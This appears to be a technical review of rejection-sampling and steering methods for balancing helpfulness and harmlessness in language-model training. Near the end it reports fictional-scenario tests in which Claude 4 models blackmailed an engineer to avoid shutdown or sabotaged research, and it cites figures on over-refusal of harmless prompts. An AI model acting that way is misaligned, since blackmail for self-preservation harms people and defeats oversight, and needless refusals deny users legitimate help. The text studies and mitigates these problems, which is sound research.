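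DeepMind's Sparrow had no cut-off. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives the score by which it chose among eight candidates:

$$R = \sigma\big(r_{\text{pref}} - \bar r_{\text{pref}}\big)\times\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the score from a preference model, $\bar r_{\text{pref}}$ is the average of such scores, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the candidate obeys rule $i$ of $n$.

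The n-th root considerably weakens the product as a soft requirement to obey every rule. Suppose there are 18 rules, and a candidate has a 99% chance of obeying each of 17 of them and a 5% chance of obeying the last. Its rule factor is 0.84, against 0.99 for a second candidate that almost certainly obeys them all. If the first candidate has a preference factor of 0.70 and the second has 0.55, the first wins by 0.59 to 0.54. Without the root, the first candidate's rule factor would be 0.04 and it would lose easily.

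DeepMind used human ratings to choose replies for Sparrow's supervised fine-tuning. It took the replies people preferred from ordinary conversations. Where people had tried to provoke a rule violation, it took replies only from dialogues that raters called at least "good" and in which Sparrow had broken no rule. The resulting model broke fewer rules than a version that was only prompted. In DeepMind's reinforcement learning experiments, training on preference alone made people like the replies much more but also increased violations. Adding both rule scores and hostile conversations produced the lowest violation rate, and people still clearly preferred the replies to the baseline's.

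### Llama 2

Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 using rejection sampling with separate scores for helpfulness and safety (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses, with different instructions for helpfulness and for safety. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons.

Llama 2 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, on the grounds that a single model would struggle to learn which response serves the user better and also tell dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. A response that is good by one standard may be bad by the other. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched annotators' preferences 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons the gap was small, 64.5% for the safety model and 62.8% for the helpfulness model, whose training data had included some safety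 comparisons. These averages include many close calls, and when annotators thought one response significantly safer, the safety model matched their preference 94.3% of the time.

Meta then needed a rule to decide which score governs a response. If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

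The tag marks prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The table applies the rule to three invented responses.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score, untagged prompt | Combined score, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Y scores highest if the prompt has no tag, and Z does if it has one. The 0.10 difference in safety between X and Y becomes a 0.80 difference in the combined score. The rule isn't a strict veto, since X would still outscore a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness of 0.05.

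On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. On a prompt without a tag, the rule would have used only helpfulness to rank the unsafe responses it missed, so it depends heavily on tagging the right prompts.

Before using the combined score, Meta applied the logit function, $\log\big(R_c/(1-R_c)\big)$, which spreads out scores close to 0 or 1, and then standardized the result. These steps made reinforcement learning more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. Like other rescalings of a single score, they don't change which response best-of-n selects. Touvron and colleagues present the whole formula as the reward for PPO. For rejection sampling, they report only that they scored responses with the best reward model available at the time.

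In each round of rejection sampling, Meta drew several responses per prompt from its latest 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. It fine-tuned its smaller models on the same selected responses. Meta kept collecting comparisons of responses from its newest models, since a reward model becomes less accurate when the responses no longer resemble its training data. It also had to adjust the sampling temperature between rounds. For a model that had already been through this training, a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest top scores when Meta drew 10 to 100 responses.

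Up to the third version, Meta trained each version only on samples from the one before. The third version was worse at writing rhymes, so Meta began to include the best samples from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues credit this change with fixing such losses, though they give no figures. Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth version and afterwards added PPO on top of it.

On about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's response to ChatGPT's 36% of the time and called it a tie 31.5% of the time. On about 2,000 prompts meant to provoke violations, the Llama 2 chat models broke safety rules about as often as the other models tested, or less often. Falcon, one of the other models, had nearly the same violation rate as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but much lower overall ratings because its replies were short and not very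 useful, a difference that measuring only violations would have missed.

Meta also varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples. According to its reward models, average safety rose substantially and average helpfulness stayed the same. False refusals also increased, which the averages did not show. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. None of these results isolates the effect of the rule that combined the two scores.

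### When the right answer is a refusal

A fixed cut-off for helpfulness rejects good refusals of dangerous requests, and a fixed cut-off for harmlessness accepts needless refusals of harmless ones. The acceptance rule can avoid both errors by taking the prompt into account. For a harmless request, it discards refusals and keeps answers that are helpful enough. For a dangerous request, it discards responses that comply and keeps refusals, preferably those that explain the danger or suggest something safer.

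Deciding which prompts are dangerous is the hard part. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 45 dangerous prompts and about 48 harmless ones. If the rule keeps only refusals for flagged prompts, more than half of the refusals in the training set will be answers to harmless requests. Checking the flagged prompts by hand would be worth the effort, since there are fewer than a hundred.

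In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generate candidates for dangerous prompts by adding an instruction that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. They add no instruction to harmless prompts. A safety classifier screens the candidates for both kinds of prompt, and the model trains on the accepted answers with the added instruction removed. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, including those for DirectRefusal, a comparison method that teaches a model to refuse without reasoning first.

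| | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Refusals of harmless prompts | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 36.1% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| DirectRefusal | 5.8% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.6% | 2.0% | 64.4% |

DirectRefusal led to fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe on StrongREJECT, but more on the other two sets of dangerous requests that Lee and colleagues used. The model trained with DirectRefusal also refused most of the harmless prompts included to test for excessive refusal. ThinkSafe's classifier checks only for safety, so it would also accept refusals of harmless prompts. That did little damage here because the original model rarely refused such prompts. A model that already refused too often would need a second test to remove those answers.

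Meta had a similar problem with Llama 2. Adding an instruction to be responsible made the model's responses safer, but it also increased false refusals on ordinary prompts and made some good responses vaguer. Meta therefore added the instruction only to prompts written to provoke unsafe responses, and kept the new response only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

### How current pipelines combine their tests

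Developers now often filter on three or more properties. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with about 41,000 dangerous prompts and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer each one according to a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded every answer on safety, use of the relevant policy, and quality of reasoning. Only 2,368 answers, or 5.8%, scored 10 on all three. Wang and colleagues then cut the set to 1,000 by removing examples from the most common sources and categories first, so that no kind of prompt would dominate.

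Such a strict rule was practical because the pool was large and the dataset was meant to be small. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on the resulting dataset raised the average safety score from 45.4% to 93.3% and lowered the average reasoning score from 60.4% to 57.4%. Across five models, the average loss in reasoning was 1.1%. The three criteria overlap, because the safety criterion covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together.

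For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, which reasons about physical tasks, Tencent checks both the final answer and the reasoning of the four candidates for each query. The answer must reach a minimum score that depends on the type of task, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, while a box drawn around an object can be nearly right. A second model rejects reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or unrelated to the image. Tencent also favors queries on which the surviving candidates agree. Agreement helps exclude lucky guesses, but it is most common on questions that are easy for the model.

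The order of the steps can matter. *EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions by searching the web. An attempt scores 1 if its format and answer are both right, 0.5 if only the format is right, and 0 otherwise. The method first discards attempts that score below 0.7, which leaves only those with both right. It then keeps the attempt with the most tool calls for each question, and finally takes the 2,000 attempts with the most tool calls overall. If it picked the attempt with the most tool calls before checking the score, a question with one correct attempt in four would survive only about 25% of the time, assuming that correctness and tool use are unrelated.

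Tests can also depend on the task. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trains an assistant that can search and speak while the user is still talking. In the first round, an attempt had to be correct, end properly, keep the model's private reasoning out of its speech, and contain at most 120 spoken words before the user finished. Of 1,320 attempts, 221 passed, but many of those had made only one search for a question that needed several, and the model trained on them did the same. The next round added a minimum number of searches for each type of question. Across the two rounds, 291 of 2,640 attempts (11%) passed.

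### The cost in samples

If each candidate has a chance $p$ of passing every test, the chance that all $n$ candidates fail is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of at least one survivor, a developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

which is roughly $3/p$ when $p$ is small. The table assumes that each test alone has a pass rate of 30%.

| Tests | Candidates that pass all of them | Samples for a 95% chance of a survivor |
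|---|---|---|
| One test | 30% | 9 |
| Two tests that tend to agree | 20% | 14 |
| Two independent tests | 9% | 32 |
| Three independent tests | 2.7% | 110 |
| Two tests that conflict | 2% | 149 |

Two conflicting tests can thus require generating more candidates than three independent ones. The developer can't predict this from the separate pass rates, because if 30% of candidates pass each test, anywhere from none to 30% may pass both. The developer therefore has to score a few hundred candidates on both criteria and count how many pass both.

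With a pass rate of 2% and a limit of 149 draws per prompt, stopping as soon as one candidate passes reduces the average to about 48 draws and keeps the same 95% chance of success. When a candidate must pass every test, the order of the tests doesn't affect which candidates survive, but running the cheapest test first and skipping the rest after a failure saves money. For 110 candidates and three independent tests, the scorers then make about 153 judgments instead of 330.

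Strict rules also require a bigger change to the model. Lee and colleagues prove that, among all distributions made up only of passing answers, the closest to the original model in KL divergence is the model's own distribution with the failures removed. At a pass rate of 2%, that distribution's divergence from the original model is 3.9, which is more than best-of-64 can reach.

### Difficult prompts disappear

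A low pass rate affects some prompts more than others. In a hypothetical dataset, half the prompts are easy, and 60% of their candidates pass each of two independent tests. The other half are hard, and only 10% of their candidates pass each test. The developer draws eight candidates per prompt and keeps one that passes both tests.

| | Easy prompts with a survivor | Hard prompts with a survivor | Hard prompts' share of the training set |
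|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 99.9% | 57% | 36% |
| Both tests | 97% | 8% | 7% |

The training set shrinks by only a third, but it loses almost all of the hard prompts. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict mainly on certain prompts, those prompts will be among the ones lost, and the model will train on almost no examples of how to handle the conflict.

Some pipelines remove hard prompts by design. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws in code, draws eight answers per query from a stronger model and drops any query without a correct one. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps only prompts that produce at least two correct and two incorrect answers. With eight samples, a prompt that a model gets right 5% of the time has a 34% chance of passing the first rule and a 6% chance of passing the second.

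The most direct remedy is to draw more candidates for prompts that have no survivor yet. In the example above, a hard prompt would need 299 candidates for a 95% chance of at least one survivor, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a few hundred important prompts. *Never Stop Thinking* offers some evidence that extra sampling helps. After several rounds of filtering that favored brief attempts, accuracy on questions that needed several searches had fallen to 40%. The developers went back to an earlier model that searched more thoroughly, drew eight attempts per question instead of four, selected the most thorough correct ones, and raised the share of multi-search questions in the training set from 15% to 35%. Accuracy recovered to 60%, though the recovery can't be credited to the extra samples alone because the developers made these changes together.

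Loosening the cut-offs takes less compute, but it lets weaker answers into the training set. If it doubles the pass rate of both tests on hard prompts, from 10% to 20%, the joint pass rate rises from 1% to 4%, and 28% of the hard prompts have a survivor among eight candidates instead of 8%. *Never Stop Thinking* originally aimed for an assistant that stayed silent until the user finished, but that rule would have rejected 755 of 762 otherwise acceptable attempts, so the paper allowed up to 120 words before then. Most survivors used nearly all of the allowance, and after training the median number of words spoken too early had fallen only from 101 to 97.

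A developer can also change the candidates so that more of them pass. The added instruction in ThinkSafe makes acceptable refusals more common, so fewer samples are discarded, but it may also change the kinds of refusal the model writes, for instance by making them all alike. *GR-SAP* (2026) compares dropping unsafe responses with having a model revise them. Revision keeps the prompt in the training set, but the revised response should go through all the tests again, since making it safer may have made it less helpful.

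### Keeping pairs on which every objective agrees

A developer who trains on pairs of answers can compare them on each objective instead of setting cut-offs. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, call a pair consistent if the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one on every objective. Many pairs in existing datasets are inconsistent. In 40% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness, the preferred answer scores no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one.

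Their gradient argument concerns the training step for a single pair. Direct preference optimization moves the model's parameters in a direction $v$ that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the two-objective versions that Xu and colleagues analyze, the second objective enters the loss as a margin. If the margin changes only the length of the step, we can write the step as $c_1 v$ for one objective and $c_2 v$ for both. The overlap between the original step and the part that the second objective adds is then

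$$(c_1 v)\cdot(c_2 v - c_1 v) = c_1\,(c_2 - c_1)\,\|v\|^2$$

Since $c_1$ is positive, the sign depends on whether the second objective lengthens the step. It lengthens the step if the preferred answer is also better on that objective, and shortens it if the preferred answer is worse. The two objectives therefore act in the same direction exactly when the pair is consistent. This argument covers only prompts in the dataset, and it assumes that the reward models correctly identify the better answer.

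To test the idea, Xu and colleagues took a Llama 3 model they had trained for harmlessness and trained it further on 10,000 helpfulness pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The last row of the table shows their proposed remedy.

| Training pairs | Harmless answers to dangerous requests | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
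| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Consistent pairs from new samples | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Dropping the inconsistent pairs avoided conflict and preserved harmlessness, but it lost about four fifths of the gain in helpfulness. Some of that loss may come from having fewer pairs, but the inconsistent pairs also contained much of what the model could learn about being helpful.

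For the last row, Xu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt in addition to the two original ones, then chose the consistent pair with the largest difference in helpfulness. This recovered nearly all of the helpfulness and kept most of the harmlessness. The average of the two measures was 77.78, compared with 64.41 for the original pairs, which is the reported gain of 13.37 points. Harmlessness rose by 27.9 points and helpfulness fell by 1.2, although the abstract describes an improvement in both. On HelpSteer2, the average rose by 7.8 points, with a small improvement in helpfulness.

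Both parts of the selection were necessary to get the highest average score on HelpSteer2. Choosing the pair with the largest difference in helpfulness, without requiring consistency, gave 70.0% for harmlessness and 69.6% for helpfulness. Choosing a consistent pair at random gave 86.7% for harmlessness and 55.0% for helpfulness. The full method gave 84.2% and 62.9%.

This method excludes very few prompts. With eight new samples, every prompt had a consistent pair for two objectives, and only 30 prompts lacked one for three objectives. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the method needs only one pair in which one answer is better on every objective. But the better answer may still be poor. If all ten answers to the dog question recommended a sedative, the method could select a pair in which the preferred answer gave a slightly smaller dose and clearer instructions. Rejection sampling fine-tuning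 would train on the preferred answer alone, so it would still need a minimum score for harmlessness.

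## Training one model for several trade-offs

Every acceptance rule described so far fixes one trade-off before training. A developer who selects answers with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and later wants 0.5 has to filter and train again. Covering the trade-offs between two criteria in steps of 0.1 would take 11 models, and covering three criteria would take 66. In 2023 and 2024, several groups looked for ways to choose the trade-off after training.

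### Merging models trained on one reward each

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained a separate model for each reward by reinforcement learning and then averaged the models' parameters. If $\theta_{\text{help}}$ and $\theta_{\text{harm}}$ are the parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point, the merged model is

$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{harm}}$$

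Two training runs then cover every value of $w$, and the merged model is no larger or slower than either original.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues hypothesize that the merged model scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the two models' scores. They expect this to hold when both models start from the same pretrained network, since fine-tuning then changes the parameters only a little. The hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

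In their experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, merging came close to reinforcement learning on weighted sums of the rewards, which needs a new run for every weighting. They scored each method by how far its range of trade-offs fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Merging did worse than the separate runs on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

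Merging is less reliable outside the range between the two models. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Erdogan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model separately for helpfulness and verbosity, then added the two parameter changes at different strengths. With the helpfulness change at full strength and the verbosity change raised to as much as five times its trained strength, helpfulness collapsed at some settings. A version that trained a linear approximation of the model changed smoothly over the same range.

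### Writing the scores into the prompt

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to rate answers from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humor and toxicity. They used it to label existing conversations, wrote each answer's ratings into its prompt, and fine-tuned a single language model on the result. Bad answers stayed in the training set, labeled as bad. Users can then ask the language model for, say, a quality of 9 and a toxicity of 0.

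If $r(x,y)$ is the list of scores that answer $y$ received, the loss is the usual supervised one with the scores added to the prompt:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta\big(y \mid x,\, r(x,y)\big)$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a request for scores $s$ would produce answers with the distribution

$$p(y \mid x, s) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) = s]}{P(s \mid x)}$$

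where $p(y \mid x)$ describes the answers in the training data and $P(s \mid x)$ is the share of them with exactly those scores. This is the formula for a pass/fail filter, and the test is whether an answer has the requested scores. The model in effect learns one filter for every combination of scores, and the user picks a filter by writing the prompt.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to trade-offs between conflicting rewards. They scored the answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with public reward models, standardized the scores, and added them to the prompts, rounded to one decimal place. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both good and bad answers.

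Few answers in that data scored well on both rewards, so Yang and colleagues had the new model write more answers. For each of 20,000 prompts, they requested the highest possible score on every reward except one, and a random score on that one. They scored the answers, discarded some, and trained again with the actual scores in the prompts instead of the requested ones, so even an answer that missed its target was correctly labeled.

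### Discarding only what fails every test

Yang and colleagues call their acceptance rule multi-objective rejection sampling. It discards an answer only if every score is at or below its threshold. They set each threshold at the 0.7 quantile, the value that 70% of scores do not exceed.

Requiring an answer to reach every threshold has nearly the opposite effect. With both thresholds at 0.65, the rule from Rewards-in-Context discards only one of the six answers to the dog question, E, which scores 0.60 on both criteria. Requiring answers to reach both thresholds discards all of them except B. The table compares the two rules when 30% of answers pass each test, using the same cases as the earlier table on sampling.

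| Tests | Pass every test | Pass at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Two that tend to agree | 20% | 40% |
| Two independent | 9% | 51% |
| Two that conflict | 2% | 58% |
| Three independent | 2.7% | 66% |

When criteria conflict, the strict rule needs more samples to find a response it can keep, while the loose rule keeps a larger share of responses. Adding a third criterion has the same effect. The loose rule therefore needs few samples, and most of the hard prompts that a strict rule would eliminate stay in the training set.

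It also keeps A, the answer that names a sedative and a dose. In ordinary fine-tuning that would be a serious mistake, because a model that perfectly learned a training set with equal numbers of A, B, C, D and F would give answer A one time in five. With scores in the prompt, A is only an example of how to respond to a request for a helpfulness of 0.95 and a harmlessness of 0.20. Someone who requests a harmlessness of 0.90 should get an answer like C.

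Filtering also matters less here. According to the formula above, discarding E doesn't change what the model should write for any other combination of scores. It only lets the developer devote more of the training to combinations that people are likely to request. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that training on the new samples without discarding any gave most of the improvement, and that the rejection rule added only a little.

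This method relies on accurate scores. If the harmlessness scorer scored A at 0.90, the model would learn to recommend sedatives to people who had asked for a harmless answer. The prompt also has to include the scores whenever someone uses the model, because they specify which kind of answer to give.

### Results for helpful, harmless and humorous answers

Users think in terms of priorities rather than reward scores, so Yang and colleagues convert priority weights into target scores. With two rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the maximum score as its target. A reward with a smaller weight $w$ gets a target $2w$ of the way from the minimum to the maximum. The scale runs from about −4 to +4 standard deviations, so a weight of 0.3 on harmlessness gives targets of +4 for helpfulness and +0.8 for harmlessness. Equal weights give a target of +4 for both. If scores are normally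 distributed, only about one answer in 30,000 reaches +4 on even one reward, so the method relies on the targets to move the model's answers in the right direction, even if the answers don't reach them.

Yang and colleagues' model achieved better combinations of average reward scores than merged models or reinforcement learning on weighted rewards, both for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humor against helpfulness. With equal weights on all three rewards, its scores were the most balanced. But the reward models that labeled the training data also scored the results, so the gains may partly reflect those models' errors.

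The method also used far less computing time.

| Method | Training runs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on weighted rewards | 5 | 1,477.1 |
| Merged models | 2 | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, existing data only | 1 | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context, after two rounds of new samples | 1 | 153.2 |

Much of the tenfold saving comes from training one model instead of five. A single reinforcement learning run took about 295 hours, so a developer who wanted only one trade-off would have saved about half that time.

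*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same methods with a new one. The new method also puts the trade-off in the prompt, but it trains by reinforcement learning and penalizes results that depart from the requested trade-off. In the table, coverage is the area of score combinations that at least one of a method's settings matches or beats. Order is a rank correlation that equals 1 if every increase in a criterion's weight shifts the balance of average scores toward that criterion.

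| Method | Coverage, harmless–helpful | Coverage, humor–helpful | Order, harmless–helpful | Order, humor–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 9.26 | 6.69 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Weighted rewards | 9.05 | 6.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Merged models | 8.91 | 6.10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| He and colleagues' method | 10.22 | 14.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rewards-in-Context again did about as well as reinforcement learning on weighted rewards, but its results matched the requested order less closely than those of the other methods. Its correlation of 0.78 means that roughly six of the 55 pairs among its 11 settings came out in the wrong order. The perfect score for weighted rewards is weaker evidence than it would be with more settings, because it comes from only five.

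Yang and colleagues also report that their method failed when two rewards were positively correlated, because the model mostly followed one and ignored the other. This matters little when two reward models measure nearly the same thing. But the length and reading difficulty of a summary had a correlation of 0.35, and a reader might well want a long summary in simple words.

### Keeping the best answer for each direction

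Directional Preference Alignment, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, puts priorities in the prompt instead of target scores. A user specifies a direction $(v_1, v_2)$ with $v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$, and the score of an answer is a weighted sum:

$$R = v_1\, r_{\text{help}} + v_2\, r_{\text{verb}}$$

The two criteria were helpfulness and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Helpful answers tend to be long anyway, so Wang and colleagues only used directions that gave verbosity zero or negative weight. Suppose a long answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a short one scores 70 and 40. The long answer scores higher in the direction (1, 0), by 80 to 70, but the short one scores higher in the direction (0.8, −0.6), by 32 to 22.

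For each prompt, Wang and colleagues drew five directions at random, sampled 16 answers for each, and kept the best one. This is ordinary best-of-16, except that the direction stays in the prompt during training, so the same question can appear with a long answer under one direction and a short one under another. The sampling model must already respond to directions in the prompt, so for the first round they used a model trained with SteerLM.

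They ran four rounds on Mistral-7B. Each round restarted from the same supervised model and used the half of the prompts that the sampling model had not trained on. About 15% of the training answers came from the original dataset, to limit the loss of other abilities.

On 2,000 held-out prompts, the first round already gave better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM or Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained by direct preference optimization. Each later round improved on the one before. However, these scores came from the same reward model that had picked the training answers. Wang and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The model still beat SteerLM on this benchmark but was only competitive with Zephyr-β.

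Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rank answers differently. Selection could also have contributed, since four rounds of best-of-16 create many opportunities to select answers that the reward model scores too highly. Either way, the gains on the first test overstated the improvement measured by another judge.

Because the method ranks answers by a weighted sum, no direction would ever select B from the six answers to the dog question.

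### How far the setting moves the model

A model given the desired trade-off as a number in its prompt may adjust its behavior too little to be useful. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) compares prompts with a more direct control, in which a model has two adapters (small sets of added parameters), one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The requested trade-off sets how strongly each adapter acts. During training, it also sets the weight on each reward, so the adapters learn together under many mixtures of the two rewards.

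Karouzos and Aletras took the prompt-based method in their comparison from *Conditioned Language Policy*, a 2024 framework for steerable models, and trained both methods by reinforcement learning. With Qwen3.5-9B, moving across the full range of settings changed average helpfulness by 1.93 points and average harmlessness by 1.98 with adapters, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 with the prompt. They point out that a model has to learn how a number in its prompt should affect its answers, whereas an adapter changes the parameters directly.

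The gap was much smaller with Qwen3-4B. Adapters changed the two averages by 0.79 and 0.32, and He and colleagues' prompt-based method changed them by 0.58 and 0.30. These results aren't direct evidence about Rewards-in-Context or Directional Preference Alignment, which use supervised training, but they are a good reason for developers to measure how much a setting changes the model's output before offering it to users.

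The mixture of adapters and the reward weights had to vary together during training. When Karouzos and Aletras varied only one of them, the range on Qwen3.5-9B shrank to less than 0.2 points on each criterion. The full method needed 32,000 sampled answers, the same as the prompt-based method. Merging two separately trained models needed 64,000, and training separately for five fixed trade-offs needed 160,000.

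A setting that works well on average may do badly on a particular question. The adapter model's answer to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights, and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness. This last answer was also the most helpful of the three, so it was better than the equal-weights answer on both measures.

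### Requests that no answer can meet

A user who writes target scores can ask for something impossible. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and almost no length. When no response can have the requested scores, $P(s \mid x)$ is zero in the formula for score-conditioned training and the distribution is undefined, so the training data do not determine what the model will write. For the dog question, a user might request 0.95 on both criteria, although no candidate scores above 0.65 on both. The model might write something like A or D, and the user could not know in advance which score would be lower.

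Even when a request is possible, the original SteerLM method doesn't check that the answers have the requested attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a second version that samples several answers to each request and trains the model to favor those whose predicted attributes match the request.

Directions avoid impossible requests, because any group of candidates has a best one for each direction. But the user can't specify the level of any score. If all 16 candidates for a direction that favors harmlessness are dangerous, the rule keeps the least dangerous one and labels it as what such a user wants.

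### Harmful requests and who sets the limits

Score-conditioned training includes the harmful answers that a strict filter would remove, and teaches the model to produce them on request. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user wanted to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With no weight on harmlessness, the model listed the documents to forge. With equal weights, it gave ordinary advice on applying for a job. With all the weight on harmlessness, it said it didn't understand the question, which was safe but unhelpful.

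Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could exploit this, say that every method of this kind has the same problem, and recommend additional checks and filters. A company that runs the model on its own servers can write the scores itself and remove any that users type, but it can't do this once people download the model.

Hiding the scores may not be enough, because the model receives them in the same stream of text as everything else. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steerable by Design* that this lets other text in the prompt override the controls. They built a three-billion-parameter model that receives its controls through a separate encoder, which ordinary text cannot alter. It withstood adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based control in comparable models. However, they trained it this way from the start of pretraining, so a developer fine-tuning an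 existing model can't simply adopt the design.

Rame and colleagues object that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the choice to engineers and makes it less transparent. An adjustable model gives users more say, but engineers still choose the criteria, the permitted range and the default setting, which many users will never change.

Deciding which attributes users can adjust takes judgment. For SteerLM, Dong and colleagues used human ratings of 13 attributes and made seven adjustable. They left out hate speech and personal information because they thought nobody should want to turn these on, but kept toxicity because a game developer might want a rude character. NVIDIA, where they worked, later released a 70-billion-parameter SteerLM model and described its user controls as creativity, complexity and verbosity. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful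 output before release and restricting them where necessary.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by setting a minimum for harmlessness in the filter and putting only the other criteria in the prompt. With a minimum of 0.65, the filter keeps answers B, C and D to the dog question. The model can then learn to give a fuller or more cautious answer on request, without training on an answer that includes a dose.

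## When the answers that pass are still poor training examples

An acceptance rule can only choose among answers the model has already written, which may not include the one a developer wants. It also can only use the scores it receives. Even when every answer in the training set has perfect scores, the model may learn something unintended from them.

### What the model never writes

A pass/fail filter only rescales the probabilities of passing answers, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays there. A probability of one in a million is hardly better, since a developer would need to sample about three million answers for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

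Rare answers also stay rare relative to the other answers that pass. Suppose a model responds to requests like the one about the neighbor's dog with a bare refusal 60% of the time, explains the danger 2% of the time, and otherwise names a sedative. After filtering for harmlessness, 97% of the kept answers are bare refusals and 3% explain the danger. A second test could select only the explanations, though the model would have to generate many answers for each one kept, and the test couldn't select an explanation better than the best one the model generates.

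The choice of prompts limits the training set too. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a lack of training prompts in which the model had tools that let it act by itself. Most of the models' training in helpful and harmless behavior had been ordinary chat. Filtering chat answers more strictly can't supply examples of good behavior with tools.

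### Good behavior that taught the model little

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to correct the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The average rate across the three was 22%.

They first used Claude to write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then used a judge model to remove the transcripts in which the assistant took the unethical option, and fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the rest. This is rejection sampling fine-tuning with good behavior as the criterion. Misbehavior fell only to 15%. Filtering by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning worked even less well, probably because that model judged behavior in such scenarios poorly.

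Next, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt during sampling and removed it before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They applied the same filter, so both training sets contained only good behavior.

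| Training data | Misbehavior after training |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Filtered transcripts, no added instruction | 15% |
| Filtered transcripts, best added instruction | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens instead of 30 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

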